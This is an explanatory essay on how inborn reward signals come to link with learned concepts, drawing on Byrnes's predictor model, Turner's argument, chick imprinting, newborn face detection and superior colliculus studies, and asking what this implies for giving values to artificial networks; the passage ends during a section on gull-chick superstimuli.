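# How innate reward signals attach to learned concepts, and whether the same link would form in artificial networks

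## How could a fixed reward signal find a learned idea?

A person who hears "there's a spider behind you" may flinch before seeing anything. The flinch is an inborn reflex, and circuits low in the brain can trigger it when something small and dark moves fast towards the body. Those circuits cannot process language. The sentence brings to mind the idea of a spider, which the person built up over years in a different part of the brain, and somehow that idea can now trigger the reflex. Much of what people and other animals care about works the same way. A brain has to learn to recognise a friend's distress or a good reputation, but the signals that make these things matter come from circuits that genes laid down before that learning. Neuroscientists have not settled how the two connect, and AI researchers would like to know whether the same connection would form in an artificial network.

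In the study of learning, reward means a signal that marks a state as good or bad and so changes what the learner does later. Value means a forecast of reward. For example, a rat that has found food at the end of a corridor comes to value the corridor. A person's "values" are the things that person cares about, and how far those follow from reward is disputed.

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into what he calls the Steering Subsystem and the Learning Subsystem. He places the innate circuitry of the Steering Subsystem mainly in the brainstem and in the hypothalamus, a small structure above it that governs hunger, hormones, mating and aggression. The Learning Subsystem contains the learned model of the world and includes the cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain), the striatum beneath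 it, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Within the striatum is the nucleus accumbens, which figures in most accounts of reward. Byrnes estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain.

Innate circuitry gets its own sensory input. Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, explains in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, responds to motion, faces and threats without the cortex having to process them first. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the animal run. Dopamine neurons carry reward signals from the midbrain to the parts of the brain that learn, and the firing of many of them tracks the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted.

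### Turner's argument from unpredictable locations

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that genes cannot wire an innate reaction directly to a learned concept. He reasoned that if the cortex starts with more or less random connections, the location of each person's concept of death depends on experience, and nobody could have specified its neural code beforehand. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. Genes can steer a growing nerve fibre towards a certain type of cell in a certain place, but no cell represents death yet when the fibre grows.

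Turner argues that genes cannot specify a circuit that fires only when a person is thinking about death, though he accepts that they shape the whole brain and so, indirectly, every concept in it. On the same grounds, he rules out inborn detectors for thoughts about one's family, for the belief that someone is running a scam, and for another person's higher status. He compares the genome's position to that of engineers who want an AI system to value trees. The trained system will probably contain some concept of a tree, but before training nobody can write the code that would find it.

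Sensory inputs are different because they arrive at places that genes fix. The cells that carry signals out of the retina sit in the same position in everyone, so Turner had no objection to an inborn detector for cute faces that takes input from those cells and releases reward. But such a detector responds to a pattern of light, so it would not release reward when a person merely thinks about a baby.

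Turner laid out three possibilities, at least one of which must hold. The first is that genes overcame the problem by a method that AI designers could copy, and the second is that they did so by a method designers cannot copy. The third is that genes have no direct access to most learned concepts, so what people care about must develop from simpler ingredients such as sensory triggers, reward circuits and learning rules. Turner argued for the third, and thought that either it or the first would be enormous news for AI alignment.

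A fixed reward circuit could find a learned concept if the concept formed in a predictable place. Edge detectors develop in one area of the visual cortex and shape detectors in the next, and perhaps the concept of a person reliably develops at some fixed distance from both. Turner objected that people blind from birth develop a very different layout. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person, and they would lack whatever concern for others it was supposed to produce. But blind people care about others as much as anyone does, so either the circuit does not exist or it explains little of that concern.

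Turner at first put the chance that evolution had found some workaround at less than 4 percent. He raised it to 8 percent after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then cut it to 3 percent in August 2022 because of an old critique of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. Lorenz had called the pecking of chicks innate. Daniel Lehrman replied in the 1950s that pecking grows out of movements the embryo makes inside the egg, and that calling it "innate" had only stopped people from investigating. Turner's figures are his own judgement, not the result of a calculation. Lehrman's critique is also weaker evidence than the last revision suggests, because it is a reason not to assume a mechanism but doesn't show that genes lack one.

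Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought Turner had the evolutionary order backwards. Animals regulated hunger, danger and mating through hormones and simple control circuits long before they had a cortex, and some organisms with no nervous system seek food and avoid harm. When the cortex evolved, it received signals about the state of the body from these older systems, and part of its function was to predict those signals. Concepts that help to predict fear or hunger are therefore linked to fear or hunger from the moment they form, so the older systems don't have to locate them afterwards. As a test, Kulveit suggested imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, which produces a bodily response.

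Turner agreed that he should have discussed this history, but he asked what evidence showed that the arrangement extends to abstract concepts. He also did not see how bodily signals would make something like love for one's family any easier to specify. The two positions are closer than they seemed in the exchange, because Kulveit does not need the inborn concept detector that Turner rules out. He describes an indirect route, which Turner had left open. Kulveit adds that the reference points could be signals of fear, hunger or arousal, which genes control and which are useful for the cortex to predict. This does not settle whether prediction would tie those signals to the right concept.

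### How much of the cortex is prewired

Turner's argument depends on the cortex starting out unformed, and neuroscientists disagree about whether it does. Byrnes defends a strong version of this claim, that the cortex learns from scratch. He means that an area's early outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, like those of an artificial network whose connection strengths begin as random numbers. Genes can still specify a lot, including the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between areas and when each area learns fastest. He cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. He also thinks that every part of the cortex runs a broadly similar algorithm, which would be hard to explain if each part had its own built-in skill.

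He says the largest part of his confidence comes from having assumed the hypothesis for years and kept finding good explanations. That will not persuade many of the people he lists as likely opponents, including Steven Pinker and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who hold that the mind contains many evolved, special-purpose modules.

Brain imaging of blind people gives the opponents some support and bears directly on Turner's best evidence. In sighted people, a patch of cortex called the fusiform face area responds strongly to faces. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that it also becomes active in people blind from birth when they feel a three-dimensional model of a face, and Kanwisher told MIT News that the patch develops "in the same location" without any visual input. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) played sounds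 associated with faces, bodies, scenes and objects to 14 congenitally blind participants, and concluded that the division of ventral visual cortex into categories does not originate in visual experience. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023) trained blind volunteers to recognise schematic faces converted into sound and found that the left-hand patch responded preferentially to faces.

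Other researchers interpret the same tissue differently. *Visual experience is necessary for dissociating face and language processing*, a talk about a study of 12 congenitally blind English speakers, hypothesized that this location responds to language in blind people. The preprint *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses* (2024) also attributes the separation of face and language processing partly to sight.

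Studies of infants do not settle the question either. Nature Asia reports that Cliona O'Doherty and colleagues scanned 130 two-month-olds as they looked at pictures from 12 categories, and could tell from activity in the visual cortex which category a baby was viewing. But babies of that age have already had a lot of practice at seeing, since Byrnes puts the waking experience of a three-month-old at about four million seconds. Some specialised patches of cortex clearly do come from learning. The position paper *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* describes monkeys that developed patches selective for letters and numbers after intensive early training on those symbols, which monkeys do not encounter in the wild.

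The imaging work weakens Turner's appeal to blind people, whose cortex seems to keep more of the usual layout than he supposed. A harder case for fixed locations comes from children who lose half the brain to surgery. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought them up in November 2025 in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, as an objection to a guess of his own. The guess was that evolution had tied social desires to something like "GPS coordinates" in the cortex. These children keep all their brain regions, Sutskever said, squeezed into the remaining hemisphere, so the coordinates cannot be fixed. (A region that moved to the matching spot on the other side would still have a fairly predictable address, so this is not quite conclusive.)

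Even on a generous reading, the evidence for prewiring shows at most that genes specify a rough map of the cortex. A patch that prefers faces is far less specific than a cell that represents "my friend is disappointed in me", and Turner noted that his conclusion could hold even if the cortex is partly prewired. A rough map could still help by connecting visual areas to one innate circuit and auditory areas to another, which would narrow any later search.

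### A predictor that learns the link

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, revised March 2025) treats the puzzle as a case of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols come to connect with things in the world. Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks he is stupid. Some pattern of activity in his cortex represents this, and he feels hurt. Turner's objection applies to the claim that genes wired the pattern to the hurt. If the brain learned the connection instead, we still need to know what signal it learned from, because a learning rule needs some signal to correct it.

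Byrnes's solution is a predictor he calls a Thought Assessor. It takes in the activity of thousands of features in the learned model at once, in no particular order, and outputs a single number that forecasts one innate signal, such as the one that accompanies a flinch. A moment later the innate circuitry either produces that signal or does not, and the result serves as the teaching signal. Connections from features that improved the forecast grow stronger, while the others fade. Genes have to fix only where the output goes and where the teaching signal comes from, both of which are in innate circuitry. The inputs from the learned model can start out connected to almost anything. He expects hundreds or thousands of these predictors, mostly in the striatum and neighbouring areas.

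One reader of Turner's argument had similarly proposed that genes might identify a concept by example. They might store a few crude images of trees, for instance, and later find the neuron that responds to them most. In a related idea, proxy matching, a simple innate detector identifies the learned detector early in life. With a predictor, the examples come from the animal's own encounters instead of its genes.

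In its simplest form the arithmetic is short. Let x be the list of feature activities, w the list of connection strengths or weights, and r the innate signal that follows. The forecast is the weighted sum w·x, and after each encounter the weights change by

Δw = α(r − w·x)x

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The bracket is the error in the forecast. Multiplying the error by x means that only the features active at the time have their weights adjusted, and that they move in whichever direction would have made the error smaller. Mathematically this is gradient descent on the squared error ½(r − w·x)². It needs only one layer of adjustable connections, which Byrnes considers easy for real neurons; passing errors back through several layers is much harder for them.

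Suppose the learned model has three features, for a spider, a basement and a companion, each on (1) or off (0). All weights start at zero and α is 0.5. The innate circuitry sends r = 1 when something skitters towards the body and r = 0 when nothing does.

| Encounter | x (spider, basement, companion) | r | Forecast | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the basement | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
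| Basement with a companion | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25, −0.25) |
| Spider upstairs, with a companion | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | (0.875, 0.25, 0.125) |
| Basement alone | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | (0.875, 0.125, 0.125) |
| Companion upstairs | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.125 | (0.875, 0.125, 0.0625) |

The basement gets some of the weight after the first fright and loses most of it over later visits. If the five encounters kept repeating, the weights would settle at (1, 0, 0).

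Now the person, alone upstairs, hears the word "spider" on the radio. The word activates only the spider feature, so x is (1, 0, 0) and the forecast is 0.875. If the innate circuitry triggers a flinch at any forecast above 0.6, the person flinches, although no inborn detector has responded. The learned model, not the predictor, linked the word to the animal by using one feature for both. Had it kept the word and the sight of a spider as separate features, the weight on the word would still be zero and hearing it would have had no effect.

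Once forecasts can cause flinches, false alarms can reinforce themselves indefinitely if the innate circuitry counts the resulting flinch as r = 1. If it instead sends r = 0 because nothing touched the skin, the spider weight falls from 0.875 to about 0.44 after one broadcast, and the next mention doesn't cause a flinch. Byrnes's circuits can do either. In his sketch of how small children come to accept a stranger, the innate circuitry combines its own sensory cues with the predictors' forecasts, sometimes following the forecast and sometimes correcting it.

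### What a second learner would inherit

Another learner might store the same three concepts in a different order: companion, spider, basement. If we copy the trained weights across unchanged, the companion now produces a forecast of 0.875 and the spider only 0.125, so this learner flinches at companions and ignores spiders. This illustrates Turner's objection that a connection to a fixed place responds to whatever happens to be stored there.

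If the second learner instead starts from zero, with the same rule and the same five encounters, it ends with weights of (0.0625, 0.875, 0.125), and the large weight is again on the spider. The same happens for any reordering of the features. The shuffled features are x′ = Px, where P is the matrix that does the shuffling. If the two sets of weights begin as shuffled copies of each other, as two lists of zeros do, then w′·x′ = w·x. Both learners therefore make the same error, and Δw′ = α(r − w·x)Px = PΔw, so the weights remain shuffled copies at every step. The algebra also holds if P is a rotation that spreads each concept over many units. But this does not help a learner that has no concept of a spider, or one that encodes spiders in a way that no weighted sum can pick out. Engineers face the same limit when they train small classifiers, called probes, to read a concept from a network's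 internal activity.

A reward signal can therefore "transfer" from one architecture to another in different senses. One is that connections copied from one learner do the same job in the next, which reordering the features is enough to prevent. Another is that the same teaching signal, applied with the same learning rule, becomes linked to the right concept wherever it lies, as happens in the second learner.

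Transfer of values is the most demanding, since it requires the new learner to end up caring about the same things. Suppose the second learner meets spiders only in the basement, and meets one every time it goes there. Its weights stop at 0.5 for the spider and 0.5 for the basement, because that split already predicts every fright perfectly. Hearing the word "spider" on the radio now produces a forecast of 0.5 and no flinch. The signal and the rule are the same as before, but the learner's history has produced a different link. Two learners with the same weights can still have different values. An animal's flinch also reduces its reward and so changes what it plans to do, while an artificial system could compute the same forecast and not use it.

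### Marblestone's answer to Sutskever

Sutskever had raised the half-brain cases while discussing how evolution gives animals their desires. He found it easy to see how evolution could make an animal want food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical that a sensor can detect. But no sensor detects a person's standing with others. The brain must piece together a lot of information to understand a social situation, yet nearly everyone cares about their standing. Sutskever thought this desire had evolved quite recently, and he knew of no good hypothesis for how it did.

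In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a December 2025 conversation with Patel, Marblestone answered with the example of his own embarrassment at the thought that Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher, might be listening and might find that he had described LeCun's theory badly. Evolution could not have built in a response to LeCun or to podcasts, but on Marblestone's account, which he takes from Byrnes, it did not have to. Innate circuitry contains crude cues for qualities such as friendliness and status. Predictors learn to forecast the reactions those cues produce, and they come to rely on whichever neurons are useful for the forecast. The genome can stay small because it has to specify the cues and a learning rule but not the concepts, which are learned from experience.

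Some biology supports his account. A 2023 atlas of the mouse brain shows a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where a large collection of purpose-built innate circuits should appear. But this would also fit any other account in which those areas hold a lot of instinct. Evidence from fruit flies bears more directly on the mechanism. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of the fly's centre for associative learning, which looks like many teaching signals training many predictors. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond according to how closely a sung note matches the song of an older tutor. The bird had to memorise that song, so in at least one animal the reward depends partly on something learned.

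Marblestone calls the theory far from validated in its details, and thinks that testing it properly would take much larger brain-mapping projects. The social cues are the weakest part. For spiders, the starting cue is a small dark shape moving fast, but for status Marblestone mentions "some innate heuristics" without specifying them. Byrnes has gone further by proposing a circuit for human sympathy. Turner raised the same problem in 2022, after a reader suggested that rough proxies might stand in for concepts such as being cheated. He asked what specifically the proxy could be, and found every candidate he could think of implausible. If no such cue exists, the predictor has no teaching signal to learn from.

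## Chicks and newborns: innate templates that start face learning

Newly hatched chicks are a well-studied case in which a crude inborn cue leads to learned, specific recognition. A chick starts to follow its mother soon after hatching, and before long it can tell her from other hens. Biologists call this filial imprinting. The chick needs no food or other reward to imprint on an object. It only has to see the object for long enough during its first few days. In a laboratory with no hen, chicks will imprint on a rotating red box lit from inside.

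### Two processes in the chick

To measure imprinting, researchers train a chick on an object, such as the red box, and then offer it a choice between that object and another, such as a blue cylinder. The preference score is the percentage of the chick's approach directed at the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object. McCabe (2026) reports in *Filial Imprinting* that 15 minutes of training can produce a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour gives a similar score but a more stable memory. When researchers showed chicks the other object for half an hour the next day, the preference weakened in those trained for 15 minutes but not in those trained for an hour.

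The memory depends on a patch of the forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM. If surgeons remove it from both sides before training, chicks do not imprint or learn to tell one stuffed fowl from another. In one experiment, chicks that could rest undisturbed for six hours soon after training had about twice as many IMM neurons responding to the training object by the next day, and their mean preference score was 85. Chicks that researchers kept disturbing during those hours showed no such increase and scored 56. Within a day, the right IMM also helps set up a second store of the memory elsewhere in the brain, but nobody has established where.

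Another experiment suggests that chicks will approach whatever pattern the IMM has stored, even if it never came through the eyes. Researchers sent electrical pulses into the IMM for a total of five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 bursts a second. When later given a choice of two flashing lights, the chicks tended to approach the one that flashed at the rate their IMM had received. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect.

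Lesion experiments revealed the innate part of the process. In 1984 Gabriel Horn and McCabe compared the effects of IMM damage across several experiments. The damage eliminated a preference for a coloured box or cylinder but only partly removed a preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, the presumed wild ancestor of the chicken (McCabe, 2019, *Visual Imprinting in Birds*), so something besides the learned memory was drawing chicks to the fowl. Researchers took the stuffed bird apart, showed chicks the pieces in various arrangements, and found that the attraction depended on the head and neck. Later work narrowed it to the natural arrangement of the eyes and beak. Chicks with no visual experience also approached a stuffed duck, and even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

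Drugs also separate the two processes. DSP4, a toxin that acts on the brain's noradrenaline system, impairs imprinting but leaves the preference for the fowl intact. By contrast, *Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* found that chicks treated with valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, had impaired innate preferences but imprinted on artificial objects about as well as untreated chicks did. These opposite effects are hard to explain if the two abilities share a mechanism and imprinting is simply the more fragile one.

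Researchers know less about which parts of the brain produce the innate preference. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* reports that damage to several parts of the forebrain impairs learning but not the preference, and suggests that the preference depends on a route from the eye through the midbrain. Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019), in *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, found that the sight of a stuffed hen activated part of the amygdala in visually naive chicks. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* associates the innate preference for certain kinds of movement with a different structure, the septum. The innate preference does not appear in chicks that sit quietly in a dark incubator, but taking them out and putting them in a running wheel is enough to trigger it.

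A neural network that Patrick Bateson and Gabriel Horn published in 1994 shows how the two processes could connect. In McCabe's description, it has three layers. The first analyses features such as shape and colour, the second contains recognition modules with no specific role at first, and the third drives approach or withdrawal. Direct links from the first layer to the third produce the innate preference. Before training, activity in the recognition modules fluctuates at random. When a hen appears, whichever module happens to be most active captures the input and suppresses the others. A link grows stronger if both of its ends are active, and weaker if only the receiving end is. Because the direct links have already triggered approach, the link from the active module to approach grows stronger too.

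In Bateson and Horn's model, every module began with a link to approach behavior, and the one active at the right moment kept its link, so they did not have to choose which module would represent the hen. On a small scale, this answers Turner's objection that genes cannot specify in advance where a concept will form. Unlike Byrnes's predictor, the rule has no error term, so nothing corrects the link if the object never provides warmth or protection. Real chicks are somewhat more flexible. They can switch to a second object after long exposure to it, but they tend to return to the first one later.

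### CONSPEC and CONLERN in human infants

In 1975, Carolyn Goren and colleagues tested 40 newborns at a median age of nine minutes. They slowly moved a pattern in an arc in front of each baby and measured how far the baby's eyes and head turned to follow it. Of the four patterns, one was a schematic face, two had the same features in scrambled positions, and one was blank. The babies followed the face further than any of the other patterns.

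The finding was controversial, and for years most psychologists ignored it. In 1991 Mark Johnson, John Morton and two colleagues repeated the experiment with babies in their first hour of life and got the same basic result. A second replication, at another maternity hospital, indicated that both the arrangement of the features and some of their details mattered. In a third experiment, they used a different technique to track the preference over the first five months and found that it declined during the second month.

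Morton and Johnson drew on research with chicks to explain this, and proposed two mechanisms. The first, CONSPEC (from "conspecific", a member of the same species), is inborn. It contains rough information about how a face is laid out and makes the baby look at anything that matches. The second, CONLERN, starts with no special knowledge of faces and learns about whatever the baby looks at. CONSPEC corresponds to the chick's preference for a head and neck, and CONLERN to the IMM. On this theory the template doesn't have to be accurate, because in an ordinary nursery nearly everything that looks like two dark blobs above a third is a face.

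The decline in the second month fits the theory if CONLERN takes over as the cortex matures. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, note that by five months infants are more attracted to moving faces with fine detail. *Fast Detector/First Responder* explains that CONSPEC is usually placed below the cortex because the cortex is immature at birth and lower structures probably control where a newborn looks. But researchers who recorded electrical activity in the brains of babies one to four days old found a response selective for face-like patterns and traced part of it to the cortex. The signal could still have started below the cortex and travelled up.

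Some researchers suspect that newborns respond to a simpler property that faces happen to have, such as coarse detail or more elements in the top half. But newborns can tell an upright face pattern from an upside-down one, even though both have the same level of detail. Brain recordings from newborns also did not show a general preference for top-heavy patterns. Kobylkov and Vallortigara conclude that a purely sensory explanation would need several filters working together. Such a set of filters would differ from a crude template mostly in name.

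Even very young babies may already have learned something about faces. It would be unethical to raise a baby in the dark to rule this out, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from chicks.

### Animals that had never seen a face

Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024), in *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, recorded from single neurons in week-old chicks that had never seen a face. The experimenter wore a black mask, and the cages were non-reflective so the birds could not see themselves. Each chick watched a screen showing a blank head shape, on which patterns of dots appeared for half a second at a time. The patterns included an upright face, an inverted face, three dots in a line, and single features such as a beak.

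Of 540 neurons, 43 (8 percent) responded differently to the upright face than to all six other patterns. The team estimated that about 20 would pass this test by chance, based on 1,000 repeats of the analysis with shuffled trial labels. The count for faces is well above that, but not far above the counts for other patterns: 39 neurons passed the same test for the beak alone, and 33 each for the inverted face and the line. Two other results are better evidence of face selectivity. The statistical evidence for selectivity was stronger in the face neurons than in the neurons that passed by chance, which was not true for any other pattern. The face neurons also responded less strongly to faces with both eyes shifted to one side, though some of that drop could come from the selection, since the team had picked these neurons for an unusual response to the upright face.

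These neurons are in the caudolateral nidopallium, a forebrain area that combines many kinds of information and does a lot of learned categorising. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, assigns this part of the brain to learning, so a ready-made face detector there would count against his view that such areas start out unformed. His view could still hold if the neurons receive the face signal from elsewhere. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that an earlier structure had already processed the face pattern, because it could be read from the neurons' activity very soon after it appeared. They suspect the amygdala, but have not located the source.

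Experiments on monkeys, however, suggest that the cortex, at least, has no innate template for faces. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2017) raised macaques without letting them see faces, then scanned their brains. The animals had not developed the patches of cortex that respond selectively to faces. They also showed no particular interest in faces, whereas normally raised monkeys looked at faces even before their own face patches had formed. Livingstone thinks monkeys are born with a map of the visual field, which she described in Scientific American's *Born Ready* as "the scaffolding on which experience acts". Faces tend to fall in the centre of the map, and she thinks repeated exposure makes that part selective for them.

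Kobylkov and Vallortigara raise two objections. Brain scans can miss face neurons if these are few and scattered. Months without any faces could also have damaged a system that was present at birth, in which case the experiment shows that faces are needed to maintain it. An earlier study by Yoichi Sugita (2008) counts against the second objection. Sugita raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see faces. They still preferred photographs of faces to photographs of objects, which would not be expected if long deprivation destroys the interest in faces. They could also tell individual faces apart, both human and monkey. After a month of seeing faces of only one species, they became specialists in those and had great difficulty telling apart faces of the other.

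Two teams raised monkeys without letting them see faces and got opposite results on whether the monkeys liked to look at faces. The teams used different pictures and tests, and nobody has shown which difference was responsible. Sugita did not look for face patches, so both studies allow for an innate preference that exists without such patches. Sugita's monkeys also specialised quickly, which looks a lot like CONLERN.

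### The superior colliculus

If the primate template is below the cortex, the leading candidate is the superior colliculus, which can move the eyes towards something before the cortex has identified it. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) recorded from 216 neurons there that responded to pictures. The fastest responses were to three dark blobs on a bright oval. In *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, Le, Le and colleagues (2020) proposed that the colliculus contains an innate template for faces.

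Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, confirmed that the response to faces is fast, but did not confirm the route the signal takes. They showed two macaques 150 images from five categories (faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects), matched for contrast, size and level of detail. Within 50 milliseconds, neurons in the colliculus responded most to faces, well before the face patches in the cortex normally become selective. A classifier trained on the activity of 222 neurons separated faces from everything else with 80 percent accuracy at 60 milliseconds.

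The team then injected a drug to silence the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. Neurons in the colliculus stopped responding to almost any picture, even though the drug did not affect the fibres that run there directly from the eye. The face signal therefore most likely travels from the eye to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, and then down to the colliculus. For adult macaques, this contradicts Marblestone's claim that the colliculus can respond to faces without help from the cortex.

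An innate template remains possible despite this result. The team built a model of the primary visual cortex from simple edge filters, and a classifier that read the filters' output could also pick out faces about 80 percent of the time. The brain would need only the earliest and simplest stage of cortical processing, and genes could still specify how the colliculus combines the output of that stage. But the researchers trained the classifier on labelled images, so the model shows that the information is available but not whether an animal is born able to use it. The drug also abolished responses to every kind of object, so the experiment could not isolate what faces in particular require. Both monkeys were adults with years of practice at looking at faces. The researchers suggest that the same circuit, if it exists at birth, could explain why newborns look at faces.

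The colliculus is also not very selective for upright faces. Several studies found that its neurons respond about equally to upright and inverted face-like patterns, and in Yu and colleagues' experiment a classifier could initially tell upright faces from inverted ones only 59 percent of the time.

Templates may exist for more than single faces. *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain* describes newly hatched chicks that approached a screen showing two hens walking towards each other rather than one showing two hens walking back to back. The paper raises the possibility that a similar template contributes to the response it reports in infants' visual areas to pairs of people facing each other. The infants were about six months old, so learning is a possible explanation there too.

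### A program that teaches itself about hands and gaze

In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman at the Weizmann Institute wrote a computer program to find out how much a learner could get out of one crude innate detector. They chose recognising hands and telling where a person is looking, two skills that babies learn early but that were hard for computer vision. Hands change shape constantly and take up little of the image. The visual cues to gaze are subtle, and no one labels them for the baby.

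The program's only built-in bias towards hands was a detector for "mover events", in which something already moving reaches something stationary, which then moves or changes. For example, a hand picks up a cup. The detector responds only to this sequence of motion in a small region of a video and has no information about fingers or skin. In videos of people doing everyday things, though, the mover is usually a hand.

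The program then learned what the image patches picked out by the detector looked like, which allowed it to find similar hands in still pictures. It also learned what tends to surround a hand, such as an arm and a shoulder. It used these surroundings to find hands in unfamiliar poses, which gave it new examples to learn from. Eventually it could locate hands in complicated positions without anyone labelling anything. When the team left out biases of this kind, training on the same video did not produce these concepts.

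The program next learned to estimate where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so a mover event also indicates roughly the direction of their gaze. The Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* explains that the program took an image of the face at the start of each event and learned to associate it with the direction from the face to the point of contact. After training, it could estimate gaze in pictures of people it had never seen. Slides from CBMM, a research centre based at MIT, describe a test on 700 images of eight people, in which the program was always tested on a person left out of its training. Its accuracy approached that of adults who judged the same kind of picture.

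Both results have limits. The program mainly detected hands that were handling objects, and it estimated gaze mostly from head direction. It also used a ready-made face detector, on the grounds that infants can detect faces before they learn to follow gaze. So the gaze result depends on two innate or early detectors instead of one. Treger and Ullman (2025) argue in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* that concepts that infants acquire early could help AI models learn about visual scenes.

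CONSPEC turns the baby's eyes towards faces, which changes what the learning system sees. The mover detector instead marks certain moments in the unaltered video as examples, much as an innate signal does when it trains one of Byrnes's predictors.

### Cannell's proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, a startup founder who writes about AI and neuroscience, thought imprinting showed how genes had solved Turner's problem. He called the solution proxy matching in a comment under Turner's essay. Genes build a simple detector, the proxy, in the older part of the brain. It responds to something like a large moving thing that stays nearby, but it cannot recognise the chick's mother. Meanwhile, the newer part of the brain learns to recognise individual objects, and one of its circuits comes to represent the mother. During a critical period, the proxy and that circuit tend to be active at the same time, which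 is enough to connect them. The learned circuit then gradually takes over the proxy's role.

The proxy only has to be better than chance at distinguishing the right circuit from the others that exist at that stage. Cannell pointed out that, before the learned circuit has matured, a person or a glider can therefore fool the proxy, and the chick will imprint on the wrong thing. When asked whether this counted as locating a concept reliably, he said it did only if the early environment was normal enough. Byrnes judges the idea "very much on the right track", apart from implementation details. He also quotes Cannell's explanation that the brain has a second, cruder set of sensory systems below the cortex because their firing helps the old circuits find their learned counterparts.

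The chick evidence supports much of Cannell's account. Chicks have an innate detector crude enough to accept a polecat, and a separate system learns the individual. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* adds that chicks form a stronger preference for objects they were already inclined to approach. There is less evidence that the learned circuit replaces the proxy. Chicks with IMM damage still favoured the stuffed fowl after training, so the innate preference was still working alongside the learned one. Human newborns fit the replacement claim better, since their tracking of schematic faces fades within months. Researchers have not observed correlated firing connect an old circuit to a new one in either species, and Cannell's account depends on that step.

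Turner's answer to imprinting was that it relies on things the animal can see, which his argument had always allowed innate detectors to use. The two men mostly agree about the chick but disagree about how many human concerns have a usable proxy, and experiments on imprinting cannot answer that.

### Why detecting a face does not make it rewarding

The effect of a face detector depends on where its output goes. The animal looks at the face if the output goes to the circuits that move the eyes, but runs away if it goes to an escape circuit. Faces become rewarding only if the signal also reaches the neurons that carry reward, however accurate the detector is.

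An automatic reward for every face would often be a mistake, because a face can belong to a predator or to an angry member of one's own group. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, found two largely separate groups of neurons in the colliculus, one with a rapid preference for threatening faces and the other with a slower preference for fearful ones. Circuits like these could just as well drive avoidance.

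In the experiment with facing and back-to-back hens, female chicks preferred the facing pair and males had no preference, which the researchers attributed to the males' weak social motivation. Males may recognise the arrangement but have no interest in it, which would mean that detection and motivation can be separate within one species. However, the experiment did not test whether males could tell the two pairs apart.

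The newborn studies measured how far a baby's eyes and head turned. This is good evidence that the baby detected something, but it doesn't show whether the baby enjoyed the sight or would make an effort to see it again. Detection doesn't require reward, since Ullman's program finds hands and follows gaze without any reward signal.

In a more direct test, researchers exposed chicks to a red or yellow stimulus and then let them press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes of exposure, the chicks worked to see the new colour. After an hour, they chose the familiar one. Since the chicks pressed the pedal to see a colour, they were treating that sight as a reward, even though it contained no face.

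## Gulls, cuckoos and soft toys: what innate responses are triggered by

A herring gull's bill is yellow, with a red spot near the tip of the lower half. Chicks peck at the spot to make a parent bring up food. In the 1940s, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen began showing chicks cardboard gull heads to find out which features made them peck. Of the objects he tested, a thin red rod with three white rings near the tip worked best, although it looked nothing like a gull. A superstimulus is an artificial or exaggerated cue, like this rod, that triggers an innate response more strongly than the natural object does.

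### The red spot and the red rod

In the 1930s the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe offered gull chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with a natural bill and one with the bill's red spot painted yellow to match the rest. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the first head and 26 times at the second. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, compared this with results from other animals. Male sticklebacks attacked crude models with a red belly much more fiercely than accurate models without one. Robins attacked a tuft of red feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast was brown. Tinbergen argued that an innate response depends on only a few features of a scene, even when the animal can see the rest.

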